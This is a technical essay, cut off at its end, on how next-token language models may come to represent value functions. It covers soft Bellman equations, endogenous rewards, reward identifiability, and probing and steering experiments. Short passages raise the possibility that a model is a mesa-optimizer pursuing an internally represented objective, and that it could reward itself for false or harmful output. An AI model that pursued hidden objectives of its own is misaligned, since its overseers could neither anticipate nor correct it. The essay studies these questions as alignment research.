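# Why next-token predictors can learn value functions without reinforcement learning

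## What a value function is and what next-token training asks for

In machine learning, a value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. For example, a chess program's value function might take a board position and estimate White's chance of winning at 70%. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Such programs usually learn to estimate value as an explicit part of their training. Large language models, by contrast, first learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and that training includes no score for how anything turned out. Researchers have nevertheless found signals resembling value estimates inside language models, and inside networks that learned only from the moves in game records.

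Anyone predicting a chess player's moves will do better knowing who is winning, so a next-token predictor's estimate of who is winning may be only an aid to prediction. It could also be a working part of a system that steers towards outcomes of its own, which is why people in AI safety are interested in it. These two possibilities are easy to confuse without clearly defined terms.

### A game of two moves

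*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines the basic terms. A *state* is the situation the player is in. An *action* is a move the player can make in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the player receives a number called a *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the game. Many applications use a discount factor to shrink later rewards, but a short game doesn't need one.

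Suppose a player at Start goes left or right with equal probability, reaching the state Left or Right. There the player either pushes or waits, and chance then decides whether the player wins. A win brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0, so the expected return is the probability of winning.

| State | Second move | Chance of winning | How often this player chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
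| Left | Push | 60% | 75% |
| Left | Wait | 20% | 25% |
| Right | Push | 90% | 25% |
| Right | Wait | 10% | 75% |

The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. For this player, Left is worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, and Right is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Start is worth the average of the two, 0.4. The *action value*, written Q, is the expected return after taking a particular action in a state and following the policy from then on. Going left at Start has an action value of 0.5, and pushing at Right has an action value of 0.9.

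A position's value depends on the policy used to play from it. A player who pushed every time would win 60% of games from Left and 90% from Right, so Right is better for that player, though it is worse for the player in the table. A claim that a network has learned "the value" of a position is therefore incomplete without a specified policy.

The *temporal-difference (TD) error* is the reward received plus the change in estimated value from one step to the next. When the player goes from Start to Left, the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, which means the player's prospects look slightly better than before. If the player then pushes and wins, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = +0.5, where the 0 is the value once the game is over. The two errors add up to 0.6, the difference between the actual return of 1 and the original estimate of 0.4. Many reinforcement learning programs learn by adjusting each estimate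 by a fraction of its TD error, which lets them learn before the outcome is known. Sutton and Barto compare this to a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home, reaches the car five minutes later in the rain, and now expects the trip to take 40 minutes in total. The commuter can correct the first estimate by ten minutes without waiting to get home.

In their account, rewards come first and values are predictions of rewards: "Without rewards there could be no values." Next-token training supplies no rewards, so the reported findings are puzzling.

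### Training without a reward

Training adjusts a network to bring down a number called the loss. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, *Thinking into the Future* (2026) writes the next-token loss as

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 90% costs about 0.1, one of 50% costs 0.7, and one of 1% costs 4.6.

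The terms from the two-move game fit text generation quite well. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the example of a model that starts from "The color of the sky", adds "is", and then "blue". The state is the text so far, each action is a token, and the next state is that text plus the new token. The language model is the policy. The only missing part is the reward, which the text does not supply.

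In robotics and game playing, supervised training to copy recorded actions without using rewards is called *behaviour cloning*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that next-token pretraining is exactly behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss. The imitated policy can be any policy, including a bad one. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a language model on chosen example answers, is also behaviour cloning.

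The two-move game shows that a model can have a lower loss and still win less often. In the state Right, a model that copies the player exactly gives pushing a probability of 25% and waiting 75%. Its average loss is 0.56, and it wins 30% of games from there. A second model that gives pushing 90% would win 82% of games from the same state, but its average loss is 1.75, so training would move its probabilities back towards the player's.

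Writing the result at the end of each record does not change this. The result is one more token to predict, and the loss falls when the model gives it an accurate probability, whether it is a win or a defeat. The text is fixed during training, so the model's predictions cannot change what comes next.

A good copy of a policy gets similar results to the original. For a reward that the learner never sees, Foster and colleagues bound how much worse the copy can do in terms of the distance between the two policies' distributions over whole sequences. A perfect copy of the player in the table wins 40% of games from Start, as the player does. Every language model therefore has a value function in the mathematical sense once someone specifies a reward. This function is a property of the policy, and it exists even if no part of the network computes its values. The claims worth testing are about whether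 the network itself represents these values, such as something like 0.5 after a move to the left.

### Three quantities called value

Papers in this area use "value" in three senses, none of which refers to moral values. The first is the *modelled agent's value*, which is how good a situation is for the writer, player or character whose behaviour the model predicts. The second is the *own-success estimate*, an internal signal of how likely the model's own continuation is to succeed at its task. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use this sense in *The Value Axis*, where they define value as the likelihood that a model's ongoing strategy will achieve its goals. The third is the *soft value*, the log-sum-exp of the action values in a state. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) calculate it from a language model's logits, the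 raw scores the model gives to each possible next token.

A player's chance of winning can differ completely from a model's chance of predicting the next move. If White has only one legal move and is then checkmated, White's chance of winning is close to zero, but a model predicting the next move in the game record is almost certain to get it right. The two kinds of success are harder to distinguish when a chat model works on a mathematics problem, because the model is producing the words of the character who is trying to solve it.

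### Reading a quantity, using it, pursuing it

A network's intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, gives the formula for a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations at one layer, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. A researcher could look for value in a network that predicts the two-move game by recording its activations after many first moves and training a probe to output 0.5 for Left and 0.3 for Right.

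That probe would work, but it would show almost nothing. With only two states, knowing the state is equivalent to knowing its value, so the probe would work on any network that registers which way the player went. Using games with many positions, and testing on positions outside the probe's training set, removes the crudest form of this problem but not all of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem to the disconnect between the probe and the network. The probe's accuracy is evidence of what information the activations contain, but the network may never use that information.

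The usual remedy is an *intervention*, which means changing activations (steering) or deleting them (ablation) to see whether behaviour changes. Jiang and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, that separated text before and after the model had met a hidden criterion. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model worked on competition mathematics. Steering one way made the model keep to its current approach, and steering the other way made it backtrack more often. This showed that the direction affects the model's behaviour, which a probe alone could not have shown.

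Interventions can also mislead, and a failed one is weak evidence that the model ignores a quantity. A good intervention changes the target property thoroughly (completeness) and leaves other properties alone (selectivity). *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures both rather than assuming them. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe picked up spatial information at one layer of a model called BAGEL, but neither changing a single direction nor removing a larger set of directions had an effect specific to spatial tasks. The information seemed to be entangled with the model's general abilities.

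Every finding about values inside a predictor should face three questions:

- Can the quantity be read from the activations?
- Does the model use it?
- Does the model choose outputs in order to raise it?

A model can use a value estimate without choosing moves to raise it. For example, if a model predicts a player who resigns hopeless games, its estimate of that player's prospects would help determine when it outputs a resignation, and an experimenter who lowered the estimate would see resignations come sooner. Favouring high-value moves doesn't show that a model is trying to raise the estimate either, since a faithful copy of a strong player will also favour them.

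A more direct test is to raise the value estimate for one option and see whether the model picks that option more often. When Jiang and colleagues steered an option's value within the user's message, their model did not pick it more often. They interpret the signal as confidence in the model's own course rather than the desirability of the option. This is a single test, and steering the user's text may miss the point where the model chooses. A clear positive result would be a step towards showing that the model is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally.

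### Four training regimes

What a finding means depends on how the network got its training. The table applies four regimes to the state Right.

| Regime | What the network learns from in state Right | Where value enters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of moves or text alone | The move this player made, which is "wait" three times in four | Nowhere in the loss |
| Supervised training on value labels | The number 0.3, or 0.9 if the labels assume best play | It is the target |
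| Supervised training on the output of a search | "Push" every time, because a search found that it wins more often | In the search that chose the label |
| Reinforcement learning | A move of its own choosing, followed by a 1 or a 0 | Through the reward, often with a trained value estimate as well |

Most of the confusion about the evidence comes from mixing these regimes. For example, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on positions from 10 million human chess games. Their largest network learned from 15.3 billion action values calculated by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, with no explicit search during play. Because the researchers trained it to output value estimates, its success doesn't show that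 predicting the moves in chess games teaches a network who is winning.

The same study includes a variant called "behavioral cloning", a misleading name because the network learned to predict Stockfish's best move rather than the move the human had played. It was trained with the same logarithmic loss as a next-token predictor. *LM-GRASP* (2026) applies a similar method to scheduling. A local search procedure improves the order of a set of jobs, and a language model learns to reproduce the results token by token. Neither loss has a reward term, but Stockfish and the local search had already compared the options and kept the best. This selection doesn't appear in the loss formula, so finding it requires checking where the data came from.

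*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) contrasts next-token pretraining, which maximises the probability of the recorded text, with reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected total reward of what the model produces. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, has a network output devoted to value, so its value estimates can be read directly, without a probe.

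Language models in everyday use have usually had more than one kind of training. A *base model* has had only next-token pretraining. *Post-training* is any later training, including fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether pretraining or post-training produced the signal they found, so their result alone cannot show that next-token prediction is enough to produce it.

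Even a base model may have been trained on value labels, because web text can include chess games with engine evaluations printed beside the moves. Small networks trained only on move records avoid this problem, because researchers can check all of their training data.

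## Reading a language model's logits as soft values

Several papers argue that a language model's logits are already action values, so every language model contains a value function that can be read without a probe. The mathematics is correct, but it holds for every next-token predictor, including a table of letter frequencies, so it cannot by itself show that a network represents how well things are going for anyone.

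### Soft values

Let q(s, y) be the logit for token y after the text s. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π(y | s) = exp q(s, y) / Σⱼ exp q(s, j)

The logarithm of that total is the log-sum-exp of the logits, V(s) = log Σⱼ exp q(s, j). A token's log-probability is therefore its logit minus V(s).

The same formulas appear in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises its expected reward plus the entropy (unpredictability) of its choices. The best policy under this rule chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its action value, which includes the entropy of later choices as well as later rewards.

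Suppose two actions end a game with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy takes the better action 73% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58. Their sum, 1.31, is the soft value of the state, and it equals the log-sum-exp of 1 and 0. It is higher than either reward because it includes the entropy bonus. If one action were far better than the other, the soft value would be very close to that action's value, so the log-sum-exp works as a softened maximum. Many papers multiply the entropy by a temperature, which the formulas above set to 1.

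### From the chain rule to the soft Bellman equation

A Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Blondel and colleagues derive one for text from the chain rule of probability, which gives the probability of a string as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

Let r(s, y) be a reward for adding token y to the text s, and let the probability of each complete string be proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Any distribution without zero probabilities fits this description, because a string's total reward can simply be its log-probability. Take a language with four strings: aa, ab and bb each have a probability of 0.1, and ba has 0.7. Put all the reward on the last token, so that completing ba earns ln 0.7, completing any other string earns ln 0.1, and the first token earns nothing. The logits then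 follow by working backwards:

1. Nothing comes after the last token, so its logit is its reward. After a, both logits are ln 0.1, and each token has a probability of 50%. After b, the logits are ln 0.7 and ln 0.1, which give 87.5% and 12.5%.
2. The soft value of each context is the log-sum-exp of its logits. This gives V(a) = ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 and V(b) = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22.
3. The probability of opening with a is the total probability of all strings that begin with a. The opening logits must therefore include what follows, and they are 0 + ln 0.2 for a and 0 + ln 0.8 for b. The softmax returns the correct 20% and 80%.

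In longer strings the same step repeats from the end to the beginning:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

For the token that ends the string, q equals r. This is the soft Bellman equation. Versions for other problems often include a discount factor and an average over random next states. Text needs neither, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

Subtracting V(s followed by y) from both sides recovers the rewards from the logits. This takes computation proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the response. Going from rewards to logits means summing over every possible continuation, of which there are about 10⁴⁷ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of ten tokens.

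### What the equivalence guarantees

Blondel and colleagues (ICML 2026) present the result as a link between two kinds of model. An *autoregressive* model, such as an ordinary language model, predicts one token at a time. An *energy-based* model assigns one score to each whole response, then converts scores to probabilities by dividing by a total over all possible responses. The soft Bellman equation pairs each reward function with exactly one set of logits, and both define the same distribution over responses. The soft value of the prompt equals the logarithm of the energy-based model's total.

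Blondel and colleagues describe next-token models as able to look ahead because a correct probability for the first token already takes account of everything that could come after it. In most work on networks' internals, look-ahead means that a model computes its output using a representation of later words. A correct probability does not require this, since a lookup table filled with the right numbers would also satisfy the equation.

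Blondel and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of model have the same minimum loss on any data, and that the best logits and the best rewards correspond through the equation. A next-token predictor can therefore reach the energy-based model's solution without computing the enormous sum. For imperfect models, they show that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum response length. If every logit is within 0.001 of its ideal value and responses have at most 100 tokens, the divergence is at most 0.2.

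The experiments testing the theory used transformers small enough to check against every possible string. A vocabulary of eight tokens and a length of four gives 4,096 strings, and a vocabulary of four and a length of eight gives 65,536. The networks had about 3,600 to 77,000 parameters. The energy-based network took the whole string as input, while the next-token network took only the tokens so far. Both reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. After conversion through the soft Bellman equation, their logits also converged.

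That last result confirms that both networks learned the same distribution, but it doesn't show that the next-token network had settled on particular soft values. Before comparing logits, the researchers subtracted the average logit in each context, because adding a constant to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits that result from this subtraction depend only on the probabilities. In another experiment, where nearly all the probability fell on a single string, the distributions converged but the logits did not, because large changes to the logit of a very unlikely token hardly affect its probability.

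The proof that the minimum losses are equal also assumes that each model is an unlimited table whose entry for every context can be set freely. A real next-token network must compute both the immediate score and a summary of all possible futures from past tokens alone. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult, and that the equality ignores optimisation and approximation errors. They attribute the reported planning failures of next-token models to such errors rather than to the training objective. A separate theorem shows that some transformer can approximate the ideal logits as closely as desired, but the transformer's internal representations may have to grow with the vocabulary.

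### Treating the logits as a learned reward

In this equivalence, r is a way of writing down a distribution and need not represent anyone's preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning gives r a stronger meaning by inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good at earning the reward. For instance, if a driver regularly takes the slower coast road, the method might infer a reward for the view.

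The interpretation of language models' logits as soft values predates both this work and the equivalence. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) derived soft action values for individual tokens in sequence models. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. They concluded that any language model's logits are the optimal soft action values for *some* reward function. They also noted that the softmax leaves the logits with a free parameter, so these values may not change smoothly from token to token.

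Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a much larger claim: that next-token training leaves a general-purpose reward model inside every language model. They start from an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning that works from recorded data alone. It looks for the action values Q that maximise the average, over all recorded tokens, of

Q(s, y) − log Σⱼ exp Q(s, j)

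This expression is the log-probability of the recorded token under a softmax over Q. The method is therefore maximising the same quantity as next-token training, and the trained logits are a solution. Li and colleagues then use the soft Bellman equation in reverse to obtain what they call the *endogenous reward*:

r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s followed by y) = log π(y | s) + V(s) − V(s followed by y)

Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the log-probability of the response plus V(prompt). Because V(prompt) is the same for every response to a given prompt, the endogenous reward ranks those responses by their probability under the model. Li and colleagues accept this implication and note that responses frequent in the training data will receive higher rewards.

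Their main theorems assume that the training data was written by an expert whose policy is optimal, in the entropy-regularised sense, for an unknown true reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this assumption as near-optimal expert demonstrations. Let ε be the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token, H the length of a response, and α the entropy temperature. The probability that one response is better than another, computed from the endogenous reward, then differs by at most αHε/2 from the probability computed from the true reward.

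The inferred reward depends on the expert, as the two-move game shows. In the state Right, the player usually waits, although pushing wins far more often. A perfect next-token model therefore gives waiting the higher logit, and inverse reinforcement learning assigns it the higher value. The player is optimal for some reward, since the log-probabilities of the moves can always serve as one, but that reward is not winning. Similarly, the theorem relates a language model's endogenous reward to whatever reward would make the writers of its training text optimal. How closely that reward matches truth or usefulness depends on the writers.

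Li and colleagues also bound how far a model falls short of the expert after reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. This bound grows with H, while their bound for the original model grows with H². Both are upper limits, so the retrained model is not necessarily better. Blondel and colleagues cite a finding by Foster and colleagues that behaviour cloning need not require more data as tasks get longer.

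The formula for the total reward implies that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the highest-scoring policy in this training always produces the original model's most probable response. In the four-string language, it would write ba every time. Li and colleagues point out that repeating the procedure would achieve nothing further.

In their experiments on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four purpose-built reward models scored 70.1%, and the best of three methods that prompted the same language model to judge the responses scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward scored 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give about 50%. The purpose-built models were also weak on mathematics and code. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct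 has had post-training, so these scores don't isolate the contribution of next-token pretraining.

Changing the instructions in the prompt changed the endogenous reward considerably. The reward matched 76.9% of preferences in an academic dataset when the instructions favoured academic responses, and 32.0% of the same preferences when the instructions were for literature and art. The prompt can therefore adapt the reward to different criteria. This is expected of a score based on how probable a response is after a given prompt, but hard to reconcile with the model having a single, fixed set of preferences.

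In their reinforcement learning test, Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva (12.1% to 22.8%) and the smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0% to 20.4%). A gain of this kind could come from making the model's most common responses even more probable. That would help wherever the most probable response is better than a typical one, but entrench errors elsewhere. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for output that fits its learned patterns but is false or harmful.

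### Identical predictions, different values

The four-string example placed all the reward on the last token, which was an arbitrary choice. The table compares it with two others.

| | All reward on the last token | Each token's reward is its log-probability | Rewards chosen to favour a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value after a | ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 | 0 | 5 |
| Soft value after b | ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 | 0 | −5 |
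| Opening logits for a, b | −1.61, −0.22 | −1.61, −0.22 | −1.61, −0.22 |
| Logits after a for a, b | −2.30, −2.30 | −0.69, −0.69 | 4.31, 4.31 |
| Logits after b for a, b | −0.36, −2.30 | −0.13, −2.08 | −5.13, −7.08 |
| Total reward for ba | ln 0.7 | ln 0.7 | ln 0.7 |
| Probability of ba | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

All three columns satisfy the soft Bellman equation and give every string the same probability and total reward. Yet b is the better opening in the first column, the two openings are equal in the second, and a is much better in the third. The columns' logits differ only by a constant added to both logits in a context. The next-token loss depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for all three.

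This freedom is general. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function one cares to choose, exactly one reward function makes both optimal. For text it is

r(s, y) = log π(y | s) + v(s) − v(s followed by y)

where v is the chosen value function, set to zero once the text has ended. In their words, "the optimal policy gives us no direct information about the value function." Their theorem covers endless problems with discounting, but substituting this reward into the soft Bellman equation confirms the result for finite text as well.

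With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has nk unknowns. A policy supplies only n(k − 1) constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so one number per state remains free. The four-string language has three contexts in which a token can follow, with two tokens in each, so its six rewards have three constraints and each context has one free value. The table sets the value at the start to 0 throughout and varies the other two. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same count, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats the reward as only partially identifiable from one environment.

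Cao and colleagues show that the reward can be identified, up to a constant, from an agent's behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. More text of the same kind gives a better estimate of the policy, but it adds no second discount factor, and the environment stays the same because each step still only appends the next token to the state.

If all the reward is on the last token, the soft value of an unfinished string is the logarithm of its total probability. This convention might seem the most natural, because people often judge a response or a game by how it ends, but the soft values don't depend on whether the ending is good. In the two-move game, the player goes left and right equally often, so a perfect model of the moves gives both states a soft value of ln 0.5, even though the player wins more often from Left. A common blunder also gets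 a higher soft value than a rare brilliant move.

The identity alone therefore doesn't show that a network represents a modelled agent's value, or its own chance of success. Anyone can calculate V from the particular logits a trained network produces, but there is no mathematical reason to expect V to track anyone's prospects, so experiments would have to test whether it does. A developer could add a penalty that pushes V towards zero in every context without making the best possible predictions any worse.

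### Attempts to pin the values down

Li and colleagues discuss the ambiguity in terms of *reward shaping*, which describes it but doesn't remove it. Shaping adds a function of the next state to the reward and subtracts the same function of the current state, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The endogenous reward is a shaped version of the plain log-probability, and they state that both give the same optimal policy and the same value function. They are right about the policy, as long as the comparison uses the same entropy bonus for both, but their claim about the value function conflicts with Cao and colleagues' theorem. In the table, the log-probability column differs from the other two only by shaping, and its soft values are different.

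A better defence compares two responses to the same prompt, because the prompt's soft value adds the same amount to both and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation to train on preference pairs, and Li and colleagues rely on it because they accept that the absolute reward cannot be recovered. In every column of the table, the total reward for ba exceeds the total for ab by ln 7.

These comparisons are well defined, but they cover only the probabilities of complete responses. A value function should also compare unfinished ones, such as two chess positions or two half-written proofs, and the columns differ on those. The theorem on comparisons therefore supports using a language model to rank finished answers, to the extent that probability correlates with quality, but it provides no evidence that the model tracks how well an unfinished answer is going.

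*LC-ERD* (2026) claims to eliminate the ambiguity by choosing the minimal-norm reward that fits the data, which is roughly the one with the smallest numbers. Such a rule can select one solution from many, but the next-token loss gives no reason to think that a network follows it. The paper also concedes that the logits determine V only "up to a constant", and a different constant in each context can reorder the soft values in the table.

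### Why log-probabilities can make poor judges

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well log-probabilities judge quality. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, they compared two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An *implicit* reward model scores a response by how much its log-probability has risen relative to a reference model. An *explicit* reward model applies a small linear readout to the network's hidden representation of the prompt and response, the activations it would otherwise use to predict the next token. Both learned from the same preference pairs with the same loss.

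In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they labelled as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly because they had learned to favour particular words.

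This can happen because raising the probability of one token takes probability from others in the same context, and a plausible synonym is among the most likely to lose it. If training makes "yes" a more probable answer, "certainly" may become less probable, although it means the same thing. The explicit readout has no such tradeoff between words, so raising the score of one response tends to raise the scores of others with similar hidden representations. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% no matter how long it trains.

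Larger tests gave more mixed results. The researchers trained reward models from six language models of up to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences about chat responses. On new examples of the same kind, average accuracy was 75.2% for the explicit models and 64.6% for the implicit ones. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, accuracy fell to 66.5% and 60.2% respectively. On mathematics and code, which were further from the training data, the implicit models did better, averaging 72.0% to the explicit models' 62.1%.

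Razin and colleagues also ruled out the popular explanation that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good answers to recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs but could not generate a single correct one. This is possible because a correct answer's probability can rise relative to the reference model and still be tiny. The plain log-probability that Li and colleagues use might not reveal such knowledge, because it is not compared against a reference model.

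These experiments do not directly test the endogenous reward, because the implicit models had further training on preference pairs, whereas Li and colleagues read their reward from a model without further training. However, the reference model in the formula did not explain the gap in accuracy, so the weakness is not limited to scores based on a ratio. The paraphrase test also shows that a network's hidden representations can support correct judgements where its log-probabilities give almost entirely wrong ones. This favours looking for value estimates in the activations, where a probe's readings can be compared with known outcomes, over calculating soft values from the logits.

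## Why predicting people with goals rewards estimating their prospects

The link between logits and soft values holds for any sequence of tokens, even random letters. Most text, however, comes from people who were trying to achieve something. A chess player chooses a move for where it leads, and a programmer edits a line to make the tests pass. People choose their next action based on how good each option looks to them, so information about their prospects helps predict what they will do.

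This is a statistical argument about what would lower the loss. It gives a reason to expect value estimates in a trained network, but the network might lower the loss in other ways.

### A mixture of agents

In a simple version of the argument, every author has a goal g and a *choice sensitivity* β. In state s, the author takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β Q_g(s, a)), where Q_g is the action value for someone with that goal. At β = 0 the author chooses at random, and as β grows the author picks the best action more and more reliably. (β is 1 divided by the temperature used in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.)

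The predictor sees only the earlier text or moves, h, so its best prediction averages over the goals and sensitivities that could have produced them:

p(a | s, h) = Σ P(g, β | h) × exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_g(s, b))

The first sum runs over all combinations of g and β, and the sum over b runs over the available actions.

Suppose every player wants to win, and that move A wins 90% of the time and move B wins 30%. Half the players are experts with a sensitivity of 10, and half are weak players with a sensitivity of 1.

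| | Chance of choosing A | Probability of this type at first | Probability after one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Weak player | 0.646 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Prediction for A | | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The predictor first gives A a probability of 0.82, the average for the two types of player. If the player then chooses B, Bayes' rule implies that the player is almost certainly not an expert, since an expert would choose B only about once in 400 times. The next time an identical position comes up, the predictor gives A a probability of only 0.65.

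Knowing the values lowers the expected loss on the first move to 0.47, from 0.69 when both moves are given 50%. The predictor can also use its estimate of the player's skill in other positions. If move C wins 70% of the time and move D 40%, it would give C a probability of 0.76 before seeing the player choose B, and 0.58 afterwards. In a chess network, an estimate of the player's strength would serve as β.

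Only the gap between the two moves' win rates matters in this example. If A won 65% of the time and B 5%, every prediction would be the same, so predicting this one choice gives no reason to estimate how well the player is doing overall. Predicting other choices does, because a player deciding between two lines of play compares the positions they lead to, and a player in a hopeless position may resign or gamble.

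The values that matter for prediction are the ones the player perceives. Someone who overrates B will choose it too often, and a good predictor will predict this mistake. In the two-move game, the player usually makes the worse move in the state Right. If the player's choices were based on the true chances of winning, their sensitivity would have to be about −1.4, which would mean the player was trying to lose. More likely, the player misjudges the position or acts out of habit.

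### Inferring goals from actions

Cognitive scientists had already used this mathematics to explain how people understand each other. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people expect others to plan fairly rationally and infer their goals from their actions. The planner in their model follows the same softmax rule, and an observer can predict its next action by averaging over its possible goals.

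In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through simple mazes containing three marked goals, A, B and C, and rated how likely each goal was at various points. When a dot went around a solid wall, people thought A and B about equally likely until it had passed the wall and turned towards one of them. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around, people rated B less likely much earlier, because the gap offered a shorter way to B and a dot heading there should have used it. This inference requires comparing the route taken with a better one that was available.

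Some other methods use a large dataset of people's actions to learn what they do under each goal. Baker and colleagues point out that we can predict people's behaviour in a new situation without such a dataset if we assume they are rational. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used this approach to predict how an agent would act when its environment changed. A language model has a large dataset, so it can rely on past behaviour far more than a person watching an agent in a new maze can.

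*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applied a similar idea to text. Writers have beliefs and desires, form intentions based on them, and then write. The training data contains only the writing, but a model that infers the rest can continue a document more accurately.

Andreas found evidence that predictors infer hidden facts about authors, using an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without labeling their authors. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When the network started from the average activations for one type, 89% of the statements it wrote were ones that type believed. These authors had beliefs but no goals, so the experiment doesn't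 show that predictors compute values.

An older result that Andreas discusses is closer to an estimate of value. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron's activation predicted whether a review's star rating was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, although the network never saw the ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low level changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. The neuron tracked how well a purchase had turned out for the reviewer. However, reviewers usually make their opinion obvious in the text, whereas a value function has to forecast what has not happened yet.

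According to Andreas, the model has no consistent beliefs or goals of its own across documents, only those of whichever author it is imitating. This leaves open how much the goals of simulated characters matter in their own right.

### Predicting the result

Some records include the outcome of what they describe, such as the result of a chess game, the grade on an essay, or a log entry showing that a programmer's tests passed. A model minimizes its loss on the outcome token by giving each outcome a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the probability of a win is the value under the policy that produced the data.

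Suppose records of the two-move game list only the first move and the result. After "Left", the best prediction is a 50% chance of a win, which is the value of that state. Nobody has to supply this number, because it is the average of many wins and losses. The argument doesn't assume that the player is rational.

How much judgement it takes to predict an outcome depends on where the outcome appears in the text. A result written after the last move of a chess game takes little judgement to predict if the game ended in checkmate. Predicting a resignation, or a spectator's mid-game remark that Black is lost, requires estimating who will win before checkmate settles it. Selective records can also bias these estimates. If programmers post their successful fixes more often than their failed ones, a model trained on the posts will overestimate the chance that an ordinary fix works.

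Other records give the outcome first. A file of chess games may print each result above the moves, and a match report often opens with the winner. The model then has to predict the moves given the result, which Bayes' rule describes as

P(a | s, win) = P(a | s) × P(win | s, a) / P(win | s)

The last two probabilities are the action value and the value of the state. In the state Right, the player pushes 25% of the time, but in the games they went on to win, they pushed 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 75% of the time. A model given the result can therefore predict the moves better if it has information about their values, even though every token it predicts is a move.

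### Asking for a high return

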